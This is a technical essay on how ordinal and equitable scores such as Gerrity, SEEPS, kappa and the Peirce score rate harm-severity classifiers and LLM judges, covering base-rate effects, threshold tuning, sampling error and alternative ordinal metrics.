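Taggart and Loveday prove a general rule that explains this result. Write $R_k$ for the probability that the item lies at level $k$ or below, and $P_k$, as before, for the cumulative base rate. The reasoning for ordered levels goes like this:

1. At boundary $k$, a label above the boundary has an expected penalty of $o_k R_k$, and a label below it has one of $u_k(1-R_k)$, where $o_k$ and $u_k$ are the penalties for over-calling and under-calling.
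2. An equitable score needs $u_k/o_k = P_k/(1-P_k)$. With that ratio, the higher label has the lower expected penalty exactly when $R_k < P_k$, which means that the item is more likely than the average item to lie above the boundary.
3. Penalties add up across boundaries, so raising the label by one level changes the expected penalty at one boundary only.
4. The classifier should therefore start at the lowest level and move up for as long as $R_k$ is below $P_k$.

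A crossing point is a level at which the item's cumulative probabilities go from below the base-rate ones to above them. If there is only one, it is the best label. In the example, the item's cumulative probabilities are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.985, and the base-rate ones are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. The item's are lower at every boundary and only catch up at the top level, where both are 1, so the crossing point is "severe".

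How far an item's probabilities exceed the base rates doesn't matter. An item with a 1.1% chance of severe harm, just above the 1% base rate, and similarly small margins at the other boundaries gets the same label as one that is almost certainly severe. This affects the middle levels most. An item with probabilities of 0.08, 0.84, 0.06 and 0.02 is very probably minor, but its best label is "severe" because its chances of being serious or worse (8%) and severe (2%) are each twice the base rate.

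Some items have two crossing points. If a text is harmless in most contexts and disastrous in a few, its chances of being safe and of being severe can both be above their base rates. The choice between the two labels then depends on how far each chance exceeds its base rate and on how the score weights the boundaries. Taggart and Loveday give an example with three levels and base rates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Under SEEPS, the rainfall score, the best label is the top level for an item with probabilities of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20, but the bottom level for an item with probabilities of 0.75, 0.14 and 0.11.

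If there is only one crossing point, it is the best label under every equitable score that adds up penalties boundary by boundary, whatever the weights. Other equitable scores can reward other labels. The four-level Peirce score favours the level whose probability exceeds its base rate by the largest amount, which is "minor" for the 1.5% item. With three equally common levels and probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, LEPSCAT favours the top level, while the Gerrity score favours the middle one.

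### The same item with different base rates

If the item stays the same but the test set changes to 85% safe, 9% minor, 4% serious and 2% severe, the base-rate cumulative probabilities become 0.85, 0.94 and 0.98, all lower than the item's. "Safe" is now the best label, with an expected penalty of 0.794, and "severe" is the worst, with 1.017. Adding one severe item per hundred, and a few more minor and serious ones, has changed the best label from "severe" to "safe".

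Taggart and Loveday found the same effect in an experiment with an imagined band of showers crossing a continent. The forecast was the same everywhere: a 65% chance of some rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm, with a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. The showers passed over nine places where the usual chance of rain ranged from 10% to 90%. Under one equitable score, the best single forecast was 11.6 mm in the driest place and 0 mm in the wettest. Under SEEPS, the best forecast was "heavy" where the usual chance of rain was 40% or less and "dry" where it was 70% or more.

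The effect is weaker if a classifier's probabilities move with the base rates. Suppose an evaluator created the second test set by adding harmful items of the same kinds to the first. An item with the same content is then more likely to be harmful, and Bayes' theorem changes its probabilities to roughly 0.82, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. These again exceed the base rates at every boundary, so "severe" is again the best label. The label flips if the classifier keeps reporting its old probabilities, or if two platforms with different base rates happen to have items with the same probabilities.

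A label tuned on the Gerrity score compares the item with the average item. "Severe" means that the evidence points towards more harm than usual, even if the harm is improbable. Taggart and Loveday point out that users of a rain map tuned on an equitable score may have to know the climate at each point on the map to interpret the forecast. Similarly, a moderator who sees the label "severe" would have to know the base rates of the test set.

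### Thresholds tuned on accuracy, kappa and the Peirce score

Kappa has no fixed penalty for each error, since its baseline depends on all the labels together. But it is possible to work out which probability threshold maximises it. Take two classes, and let $\pi$ be the base rate of harm. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so at the best threshold, flagging one more borderline item must change the observed disagreement by $1-\kappa$ times as much as it changes the expected disagreement. If the item has probability $r$ of being harmful, flagging it changes the two disagreements in proportion to $1-2r$ and $1-2\pi$. Setting $1-2r = (1-\kappa)(1-2\pi)$ gives

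$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,\pi$$

where $\kappa$ is the highest value the classifier can reach. The threshold is a weighted average of one half, which is the threshold for accuracy, and the base rate, which is the threshold for the Peirce score. A good classifier tuned on kappa behaves almost as if the developer had tuned it on accuracy. Linear weighted kappa applies the same formula at each boundary, with the base rate for that boundary.

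To see how much this matters, imagine 10,000 items of which 100 are severe. The classifier gives each item an internal score. These scores follow one bell curve for severe items and another for the rest, with equal spread and with centres two standard deviations apart. The developer can only choose the threshold:

| Tuned on | Flags an item if its probability of being severe exceeds | Items flagged | Severe items among them |
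|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 15 | 10 |
| Kappa | 16% | 96 | 31 |
| Peirce score | 1% | 1,655 | 84 |

Every row shows the same classifier, with the same ability to tell severe items from others. Tuning it on accuracy misses 90 of the 100 severe items, while tuning it on the Peirce score leaves staff to read 1,655 items to find 84. Tuning on the Gerrity score leads to the Peirce threshold at the top boundary, at least for items with one crossing point. A developer who tries twenty prompts for a language-model judge and keeps the one with the best score pushes the judge in the same direction as tuning a threshold on that score would.

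As harm gets rarer, these habits get more extreme. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) shows that, in bell-curve settings like this one, the classifier that maximizes kappa detects a smaller and smaller share of the rare class as its base rate approaches zero. Classifiers tuned on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation for two classes, also lost sensitivity. In one simulation, such a classifier detected 77% of positive items when they made up 30% of the data and 32% when they made up 1%.

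They are also dissatisfied with balanced accuracy, which ranks classifiers exactly as the Peirce score does. The classifier that maximises balanced accuracy flags every item whose features are more common in the rare class than in the other, however rare the class is, and they consider this failure to adapt "typically not desirable". Their compromise is a modified kappa that averages ordinary kappa and the Peirce score, with a constant $d$ that controls the mix. To maximise this score, a classifier must flag any item whose features are more than $(1+d)/d$ times as common in the rare class as in the other, or 11 times for $d = 0.1$. In the table above, the corresponding ratio is 1 for the Peirce score, about 19 for kappa and 99 for accuracy. The developer chooses $d$, so the modified kappa still doesn't settle how many false alarms a detected item is worth.

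Quadratic weighted kappa instead rewards spreading the labels out. It has the same form as Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between two measurement methods (Vallejos, 2026, *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*). Accurate averages vary less than the true values, because uncertain items get values in between. Kim, Luta and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, compared the linear predictor that maximises concordance with the usual least-squares predictor. They recommend the concordance-maximising predictor as a viable alternative for people who want closer agreement with the true values.

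The same calculation as for ordinary kappa shows how far quadratic kappa stretches the labels. Number the levels from 0 to 3, and let $m$ be the item's average level and $\mu$ the average over all items. The best label is the level nearest to

$$\mu + \frac{m-\mu}{\kappa_q}$$

where $\kappa_q$ is again the highest value within reach. An item with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.02 has an average level of 0.40, so a squared penalty alone would favour "safe". With $\mu = 0.15$ and $\kappa_q = 0.635$, the stretched value is 0.54, and the best label becomes "minor". The 1.5% item has an average of 0.185, which stretches to about 0.21 and stays "safe".

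### Do equitable scores prevent bias and hedging?

Supporters of equitable scores argue that these scores prevent distorted forecasts. Gandin and Murphy worried that penalties based only on distance would lead forecasters to predict near-normal weather more often than it occurs. According to *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP*, the paper that introduced SEEPS, equitability discourages bias and brings the distribution of forecasts closer to that of observations.

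Taggart and Loveday tested the claim about distributions in a second experiment. They simulated a quantity such as temperature and a forecaster who always knew the correct probabilities, then compared two strategies. The first was to forecast the category that contained the mean, which was also the median. This is the best strategy when the penalty is proportional to the number of categories between the forecast and the outcome. The second was to forecast the category that contained the crossing point. The three categories were equally common, so the middle one occurred 33% of the time. Taggart and Loveday's formulas imply that when the forecasts were very uncertain, the first strategy chose the middle category 66% of the time and the second 8%. When the forecaster knew more, the shares were 37% and 21%.

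Gandin and Murphy were therefore right that distance penalties lead to too many middle forecasts, but the equitable scores led to too few. When categories were unequal and uncertainty was high, forecasting the mean gave the top category too rarely, and using the crossing points gave it too often. Both errors come mostly from uncertainty, and neither type of score removes them.

The claim about hedging is harder to test because the word has two meanings. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, uses the older one, in which a forecaster hedges by stating something other than what they believe. A proper score removes any benefit from doing this. Taggart and Loveday mention an improper score that forecasters have applied to Australian seasonal outlooks, which averages the LEPSCAT rewards using the stated probabilities. Under this score, someone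 who believes the probabilities of three categories are 5%, 65% and 30% gets the best expected score by stating 0%, 0% and 100%. The older meaning hardly applies to single labels, because anyone who is uncertain and has to name one level will leave out part of what they believe.

In the newer sense, hedging means moving forecasts from one category to another, after seeing the finished table, to improve the score. Stephenson tried this on Finley's tornado forecasts. If Finley had tossed a coin for each tornado forecast and changed about half of them to "no tornado", the share of correct forecasts would have risen from 0.966 to 0.974, but the Peirce score would have halved, from 0.523 to 0.261. The Peirce score always falls in proportion to the share of tornado forecasts changed at random, so nobody can raise it by randomly moving forecasts to the most common category.

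Moving labels towards the rare levels can raise a classifier's Gerrity score without any new information about the items. Suppose the developer of Classifier A in the running example relabels everything that A calls "minor" or "serious" as "severe". A now labels 898 items "safe" and 102 "severe", 10 of which are actually severe. Its Gerrity score rises from 0.496 to 0.854, above B's 0.817, while its quadratic kappa falls from 0.797 to 0.622. B's developer could then raise B's Gerrity score to 0.869 by moving its "minor" and "serious" labels up one level each.

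Moving labels out of the middle category can improve a SEEPS score even when those labels are right more often than the category's base rate. Taggart and Loveday cite a result that, as they report it, rules this out for every category, but it holds only for the two outer ones. If we merge serious and severe, 40 of the 64 items that A labels minor are minor, far more than the base rate of 6%. Yet moving all 64 to the top level lowers A's SEEPS penalty from 0.256 to 0.172, because 9 of them belong there and the base rate of the top level is only 4%.

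Taggart and Loveday recommend dropping the claim that equitable scores discourage bias, unless its supporters define the bias and argue the claim convincingly. They also advise against calling these scores resistant to hedging when the forecasts are single values or categories, and would rather explain how the best forecast depends on the base rates. They would describe an equitable score as giving the same expected result to all forecasts with "no discrimination", instead of the usual "unskilful", because discrimination is only one part of skill. For rain, they suggest that evaluators decide which behaviour they want to encourage and then choose a score that rewards it. The same advice suits a severity classifier, where the natural starting point is how much harm each kind of error does.

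### Scores that are both proper and equitable

A developer could try to avoid the problem by scoring the probabilities and choosing the labels later. Ideally, the score would be both proper and equitable, but Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in 2008 that a large class of scores can't be both.

Their proof covers events that either happen or don't. Let $S_1(p)$ be the penalty for stating probability $p$ when the event happens, and $S_0(p)$ the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes $q$ expects a penalty of $(1-q)S_0(p) + q\,S_1(p)$. Propriety requires this to be lowest at $p = q$, so its derivative must be zero there:

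$$\frac{S_0'(p)}{S_1'(p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Equitability requires every constant forecast to have the same average penalty when the event occurs at the base rate $\pi$. The derivative of $(1-\pi)S_0(p) + \pi S_1(p)$ must then be zero for every $p$:

$$\frac{S_0'(p)}{S_1'(p)} = -\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first ratio changes with $p$ and the second is constant, so no score can be both proper and equitable. The proof assumes that the penalties are smooth functions of $p$ and that the total score is the average of the penalties for individual forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict was more general. They considered propriety more fundamental and equitability largely irrelevant for probabilities, though highly relevant for forecasts that name a single category.

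Taggart and Loveday get round the proof by giving up smoothness. For two classes, their penalty is

$$S(p) = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } p > \pi \text{ and the event does not happen} \\ 1-\pi & \text{if } p \le \pi \text{ and the event happens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score is equitable because every constant forecast has the same average penalty, $\pi(1-\pi)$, whether it is above or below the base rate $\pi$. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ expects a penalty of $\pi(1-q)$ for stating a probability above the base rate and $(1-\pi)q$ for stating one below it. The first penalty is smaller exactly when $q$ is above the base rate, so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $q$ itself, and the score is proper. A version for more levels adds up these penalties across the boundaries between levels.

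The score isn't strictly proper, though, because it depends only on which side of the base rate the stated probability falls. If 1% of items are severe, a classifier that gives an item a 1.5% chance of severe harm gets the same score as one that gives it 99%. Taggart and Loveday show the same weakness in a score for temperature forecasts. A forecaster who expects 28 °C with a standard deviation of 4, in a climate that averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 10, could state a standard deviation of 1 or 9 instead and expect an equally good score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper and would penalise a classifier for exaggerating its probabilities. However, it gives different constant forecasts different scores.

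## How base rates and small samples move the scores

A contingency table depends on how the classifier treats items at each true level and on how many items of each level the evaluator put in the test set. Dividing each row by its total removes the effect of those counts and leaves rates that describe the classifier. Classifier A labels 80% of severe items serious and 20% minor, and those rates should be much the same whether the test set holds ten severe items or a thousand, as long as the items are of the same kind. Most scores also depend on the base rates, which are the shares of test items at each true level, so they change with the makeup of the test set even when the classifier doesn't change.

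### The same classifiers on a balanced test set

Suppose an evaluator replaces the original 1,000 items with 250 from each level, and that A and B keep their row rates.

| Score | A, 90% safe | B, 90% safe | A, 250 per level | B, 250 per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.578 | 0.761 |
| Kappa | 0.679 | 0.549 | 0.437 | 0.681 |
| Linear kappa | 0.737 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
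| Quadratic kappa | 0.797 | 0.635 | 0.699 | 0.861 |
| Four-level Peirce | 0.684 | 0.735 | 0.437 | 0.681 |
| Gerrity | 0.496 | 0.817 | 0.517 | 0.790 |

A leads on the first four scores with the original mix, and B leads on all six with the balanced one. For quadratic kappa, the average penalty on a safe item is 0.04 for A and 0.24 for B, while on a severe item it is 1.6 for A and 0.2 for B. B's false alarms therefore add more penalty than A's misses when there are ninety safe items for every severe one, but less when the numbers are equal. As the mix shifts gradually from original to balanced, B overtakes A at about 76% safe, 10% minor, 8% serious and 6% severe, where both classifiers score 0.83.

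*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) simulates classifiers that answer correctly by design on 15% of items and guess at random on the rest. When 80% of both the items and the guesses are positive, kappa and the Peirce score are 0.15. When only 20% of the guesses are positive, the Peirce score is still 0.15, but kappa drops to 0.08 and Scott's pi to −0.17. Powers therefore expects a classifier's kappa to fall by about half on data with the opposite skew.

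### Why the Gerrity score still moves

According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a two-class score is unaffected by the class mix if and only if it depends only on the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The Peirce score meets this condition. The Gerrity score is an average of Peirce scores, but it still changes with the mix. B's Gerrity score falls from 0.817 to 0.790, and A's rises from 0.496 to 0.517.

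The scores move because each boundary pools several severity grades, and the mix of grades differs between the two test sets. At the top boundary, B's false alarms are the 1.1% of safe items, 6.7% of minor items and 16.7% of serious items that it labels severe. Its combined false alarm rate is 1.9% in the original test set, where 900 of these 990 items are safe, and 8.1% in the balanced set, where only a third are. A gains at the lowest boundary for a similar reason. It rarely labels serious or severe items safe, and these make up two thirds of the harmful items in the balanced set, compared with two fifths in the original, so its hit rate rises from 0.820 to 0.883.

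The four-level Peirce score changes much more than the Gerrity score, falling from 0.684 to 0.437 for A, because the base rates also determine how much weight each level gets. The Gerrity score always gives each of the three boundaries a weight of one third, so base rates can change it only by changing the mix of levels on each side of a boundary.

### How a judge shrinks the differences between models

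Evaluators who use a classifier to compare language models have a practical reason to prefer a score that ignores the mix. Recall the equation with which Collot and colleagues relate a model's true violation rate $x$ to the rate $y$ that a judge reports. Rearranged, it is

$$y = \text{FPR} + J\,x$$

The first term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's rate from another's, so the judge shrinks true differences to $J$ times their actual size.

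Of two judges tested on data with 8.3% violations, the first had the higher $J$ (0.61 against 0.49) and the second had the higher kappa and accuracy. The second judge's lead depends on the low violation rate. If each judge's true and false positive rates stay fixed, the first judge has the higher kappa once violations exceed about 14.5% of the items. At 50%, kappa equals $J$ for both judges, and the first judge also has the higher accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

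Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 judge selections. Each scenario had five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose true and false positive rates were random numbers between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They also used each score to pick a judge, based on a simulated set of labelled examples.

| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
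|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (equivalent to $J$) | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are true violations) with recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes. Balanced accuracy remained ahead when violations were rare in the labelled set, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled from the balanced setting to the one where violations were rarest. Adding labels beyond 1,000 to 2,000 examples helped little.

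The paper is inconsistent about the details. The main text gives 200 answers per model and 800 labelled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The main text also puts the extra ranking error from accuracy or F1 at 30–50%, but in the table accuracy loses twice as much as balanced accuracy, and F1 nearly three times as much. A bigger reservation is that the simulated judges follow the equation above exactly, so the simulation can show how well $J$ works despite sampling noise, but not whether real judges follow the equation. The simulation also leaves out kappa.

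Even if the equation holds, the judge with the higher $J$ isn't always the better one, because false alarms add noise to the measured rates, which matters when violations are rare. In the 8.3% case, the first judge has the higher $J$. To separate violation rates of 20% and 30%, so that the measured difference is twice its standard error, it needs about 440 answers per model and the second judge needs about 520. To separate 1% and 2%, the first needs about 27,700 and the second about 25,100, so the judge with the lower $J$ is slightly more efficient for models that rarely commit violations.

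A judge's hit rate also depends on how severe a model's harmful answers are. Suppose 10% of one model's answers are harmful, all of them minor, and 10% of another's are harmful, all of them severe. Judge A labels 75% of minor items and all severe ones as harmful. Including false positives, it reports harmful-answer rates of 9.5% and 12%, although the true rate is 10% for both models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a judge may grade some models' answers more leniently than others'.

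They also extend their measure to several classes by averaging either the recalls or the $J$ for each class against the rest. They write that the two averages stay linearly related, but this holds only when the classes are equally common. A's average recall is 0.578 on both mixes, while its average $J$ is 0.522 on the original and 0.437 on the balanced one. Neither average reflects how many levels an error spans.

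Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation to undo the shrinkage. They estimate the judge's two rates from human-labelled examples and solve for the true rate, $x = (y - \text{FPR})/J$. B labels 2.7% of the original items severe, and the correction gives (0.027 − 0.019) / 0.781 = 0.010, the true share. The correction remains valid when the class mix differs between the labelled examples and the new data, as long as the row rates are the same in both. In their simulations, three other estimators that use labelled examples became biased when the class mix differed.

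For more than two levels, Lee and colleagues replace $J$ with the whole matrix of row rates and invert it. B's matrix can be inverted, but A's can't because its column for "severe" contains only zeros. A's output alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much severe harm there is, no matter how many items A labels.

### Test sets enriched with harmful items

Random samples of real traffic contain so little severe harm that evaluators often add severe items. The effect on the scores depends on how they choose those items.

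If evaluators sample by reference level, the row rates stay the same. The evaluator with 250 items per level can multiply the four rows by 3.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04 to recover the original tables and every score computed from them. But evaluators need to know the levels in advance to sample this way. When they don't, they often ask people to check the items the classifier flagged. This distorts the row rates because harmful items that the classifier missed are less likely to reach a human.

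*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. The researchers had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read records of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as answers left where the agent could find them. People and models graded each record from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the test's results). Because flaws were rare, the researchers aimed to check 25 flagged records (graded 2 or 3) and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark.

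The study corrected for uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each checked record by one divided by its chance of selection. If people check one in seven unflagged records, each of those counts as seven. For ambiguous answer formats, people found 20 clear flaws among the 163 records they checked. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20, a raw sensitivity of 0.70, but the weighted sensitivity was 0.25. The published figures fit a sample in which people checked all 38 flagged records but, on average, only one in 6.9 unflagged records. The six misses then stand for about 41, and 14 / (14 + 41) is 0.25.

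The weights also reversed the order of the two models. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 of the same 20 flaws, a raw sensitivity of 0.60, but its weighted sensitivity was 0.45. The 95% intervals for weighted sensitivity are wide, at 0.13 to 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 to 0.70 for Sonnet, because a few heavily weighted misses determine most of the result.

For a graded score, the evaluator applies the weights to every cell of the contingency table before calculating the score. The weights correct for how the evaluator chose the items, but not for a change in the items themselves. GPT-5.4's specificity on guessable tasks (the share of unflawed records it left unflagged) was 0.44 on the development data and 0.86 on the test data, which came largely from other benchmarks. When row rates differ this much between collections, any projection to a new mix is doubtful.

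### What ten severe items can show

A classifier's Gerrity score drops by 0.033 for each severe item it misses by one level. If B had made this error on two of the eight severe items it labeled correctly, its score would have been 0.750 instead of 0.817.

The table gives approximate 95% margins for both classifiers, assuming the number of items at each level is fixed. The last two columns show which items cause the uncertainty in B's score.

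| Score | A | B | Share of B's variance from 900 safe items | Share from ten severe items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrity | 0.496 ± 0.057 | 0.817 ± 0.092 | 1% | 81% |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.797 ± 0.056 | 0.635 ± 0.065 | 88% | 2% |

Sampling error doesn't explain why the two scores rank A and B differently, and more data would only make each ranking more certain. If the errors of A and B were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.21 to 0.43 for B's lead on the Gerrity score and 0.08 to 0.25 for A's lead on quadratic kappa.

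Even a large sample can give an imprecise score if few cases reach the top level. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of rain forecasts for New South Wales covering 78,713 cases, of which 114 had very heavy rain. The automated system predicted 27 of the 114 and raised 21 false alarms at that level, while the official forecasts predicted 65 and raised 154 false alarms. On a score with fixed penalties for misses and false alarms, the two sets averaged 0.0072 and 0.0074. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0013 to 0.0015, a width equal to nearly 40% of either average score.

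### Resampling level by level

The bootstrap gives such margins for any score without a formula. To keep the mix fixed, the evaluator resamples within each reference level:

1. Group the items by reference level, keeping both classifiers' labels with each item.
2. From each group, draw as many items as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Rebuild both contingency tables and calculate each score and the difference between the classifiers.
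4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

In about 97% of such resamples, B labels six to ten of the ten severe items correctly, and that variation alone moves its Gerrity score between 0.750 and 0.884. Drawing the same items for both classifiers keeps shared difficulty from counting as uncertainty about which is better, since they often fail on the same items. If the test set has several answers to one prompt, it is safer to draw whole prompts, because those answers aren't independent evidence.

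The bootstrap fails where a classifier is always right or always wrong, because resampling can only repeat outcomes already in the data. A labels none of the ten severe items correctly, so every resample gives it a recall of exactly 0. But a classifier with a true recall of 0.31 would miss ten severe items in a row about 2.5% of the time. A's margin of 0.057 is therefore too small, and its score could be about 0.10 higher from this source alone. Mohl and colleagues likewise got no bootstrap interval for groups of records on which model and people agreed perfectly. Lee and colleagues use a simple remedy in their intervals, adding one success and one failure to each of the judge's two rates. This would put A's recall for severe items at 1/12 and B's at 9/12.

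If a sample contains no severe items, the hit rate at the top boundary is zero divided by zero, so the Gerrity score is undefined. When severe harm makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 200 items has a 13% chance of containing none. At 0.1%, even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. The evaluator can merge the top two levels for every classifier in the comparison, which is the same as averaging over the remaining boundaries, and report that the sample can't show how well the classifiers detect severe harm. Replacing the missing value with 0 or 1 would invent a result. Kappa can hide the problem because software will calculate it for the remaining levels without any warning.

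### Base rates taken from the sample

Chance also affects the penalties for errors. If 1% of traffic is severe, a random sample of 1,000 items will usually contain between 4 and 16 severe ones. In the Gerrity matrix, the penalty for grading a severe item as serious is 83 if the sample has 4 severe items and 21 if it has 16. Within one test set, most of this effect cancels out because a larger penalty applies to fewer items. However, the pooled rates still shift with the mix of severity grades, and a hit rate based on 4 items is far noisier than one based on 16.

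Using one matrix for all samples keeps the rewards and penalties the same, but classifiers that always give the same answer no longer all score 0. Suppose an evaluator applies the matrix built for ten severe items to a sample with 16 severe and 894 safe ones. A classifier that always answers "severe" scores 0.27, and one that always answers "safe" scores −0.006. Taggart and colleagues note that scores adjusted this way are no longer truly equitable. The evaluator can avoid this by using the same reference base rates in both the matrix and the table, rescaling each row of the table to its reference share. Constant classifiers then score 0 again, and results from different samples refer to the same mix of severities.

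### How many severe items are enough?

For a classifier that recognises a share $r$ of severe items, the number needed for a 95% margin of $\pm w$ on that share is roughly

$$n = \frac{3.84\; r(1-r)}{w^2}$$

The next table uses B's recall of 0.8. The third column gives the margin of error in the Gerrity score from the severe items alone, and the last column gives the number of random items you would have to label to find that many severe ones.

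| Severe items | Margin on recall | Margin on Gerrity score | Random items needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.25 | ±0.08 | 1,000 |
| 25 | ±0.16 | ±0.05 | 2,500 |
| 50 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.03 | 10,000 |
| 250 | ±0.05 | ±0.02 | 25,000 |

Comparing two classifiers takes about twice as many items as evaluating one if their errors are independent, and fewer if they tend to fail on the same items. Mohl and colleagues similarly aimed for about 100 verified flaws of each kind, enough to show that a scanner with a true sensitivity of 0.85 reaches at least about 0.78. Even with enriched sampling, they found only 62, 20, 19 and 10 flaws of the four kinds. Ruling out a common problem takes fewer records. They calculated that if people notice 80% of flaws, finding none in 75 records is enough to conclude that fewer than 5% of records have one.

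The best mix of severity levels to label depends on the score. Reweighting the rows of the set with 250 items per level to the original base rates gives B a Gerrity score of 0.817 with a margin of ±0.03, down from ±0.09 with the original 1,000 items. But the margin on B's quadratic kappa grows from ±0.065 to ±0.12, because that score depends mostly on how often B raises false alarms on safe items, and this set has only 250 safe items.

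Safe items are also needed to estimate how often a model does harm. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between two classes, based on the judge's error rates and the share of items it flags. For B at the boundary between safe and minor, the rule works out to labelling about five safe items for every harmful one.

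## Class-averaged error and stated costs as alternatives

An evaluator can also keep the 900 safe items from determining a comparison by averaging the errors within each severity level and then across levels, or by assigning a cost to each kind of error and adding up the total. Neither method requires the evaluator to imagine a guesser. However, most of the resulting measures have no fixed value for a classifier that ignores the items, so it helps to score a classifier that always answers "safe" alongside A and B.

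### Averaging the error over the levels

The mean absolute error is the average number of levels by which a label is wrong, which is 0.070 for A and 0.157 for B. Binotto and Delgado (2023), in *How to adapt the performance metrics to ordinal classification by intervals?*, give the formula for a version that suits unequal classes. It calculates the mean error separately for each reference level and then averages the results:

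$$\text{class-averaged error} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_{i+}}\sum_j n_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

| Reference label | A: mean error | B: mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| Minor | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Serious | 0.433 | 0.367 |
| Severe | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| Average | 0.499 | 0.275 |

Lower is better, so B is well ahead. Another of the listed measures uses only the error at each classifier's worst level, which is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. Balanced accuracy, the average of the four recalls, is also better for B (0.761 against 0.578 for A), but it doesn't account for how far off each error is.

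These measures use only the row rates, so unlike the Gerrity score they don't change with the mix of levels in the test set. But class-averaged error doesn't treat all constant answers alike. Always answering "safe" or "severe" has an error of 1.5, while always answering "minor" or "serious" has an error of 1.0, so a classifier that can't tell the items apart does best by choosing one of the middle levels. For the item with an 88% chance of being safe and a 1.5% chance of being severe, the Gerrity score rewards answering "severe", but the best answer under class-averaged error is "serious".

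Class averaging also makes one severe item count as much as 90 safe ones, simply because the test set has 10 severe items and 900 safe ones. It still treats all steps on the scale as equal.

### A measure that uses only the order

Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) object to that assumption in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*. They measure how far apart two levels are by the number of items that lie between them. For example, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are almost opposite verdicts on a scientific paper if reviewers hardly ever choose "accept" or "reject", but they are close together if most reviewers choose those extremes.

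For an item with reference level $j$ and predicted level $i$, the closeness is

$$\text{prox}(i,j) = -\log_2 \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}n_i + m_{ij}}{N}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of items whose reference label is $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is the number at the levels from $i$ to $j$, excluding $i$ but including $j$. If the label is correct, $m_{ij}$ is zero. The closeness measure adds up these values over all items and divides by the total for a perfect classifier.

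In the running example, a severe item scores 7.64 if the classifier labels it severe, 5.32 for serious, 3.84 for minor and 0.86 for safe. A safe item scores 1.15 if labelled safe and 0.01 if labelled severe. Labelling a severe item safe therefore loses about six times as many points as labelling a safe item severe. This ratio is far smaller than under the Gerrity score, because the logarithm dampens the effect of rarity. A and B nearly tie, at 0.909 and 0.903. The classifier that always answers "safe" gets 0.707.

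Amigó and colleagues argue for their measure with three formal requirements:

- Ordinal invariance: replacing the numbers of the levels with any others in the same order leaves the score unchanged.
- Ordinal monotonicity: moving a label closer to the reference label raises the score.
- Imbalance: if two levels lie on either side of a third, moving an item from the smaller one to the middle lowers the score more than moving an item from the larger one.

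| Score | Invariance | Monotonicity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no |
| Kappa | yes | no | yes |
| Weighted kappa | no | yes, with suitable weights | depends on the weights |
| Mean absolute error | no | yes | no |
| Class-averaged error | no | yes | yes |
| Closeness measure | yes | yes | yes |
| Gerrity score | yes | yes | always with three levels, not always with four |

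The last row isn't in Amigó and colleagues' analysis, but it follows from the Gerrity penalties. With three levels, the Gerrity score meets all the requirements, so the closeness measure is unique in doing so only among the measures they compared. With four levels, the Gerrity score can fail the imbalance requirement. If 30% of items are safe, 10% minor, 25% serious and 35% severe, the penalty is 1.11 for calling a safe item minor but 0.56 for calling a serious item minor, although serious items are rarer. The score passes with the base rates of the running example.

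Kappa can give a classifier a lower score even when its labels are closer to the reference on every item. Suppose three items have reference levels of 3, 4 and 5 on a five-level scale. One classifier labels them 1, 2 and 3, and another labels them 2, 3 and 4. The second is closer on every item, but its kappa is −0.29 and the first one's is −0.13. The second scores lower because the set of levels it uses overlaps more with the reference levels, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

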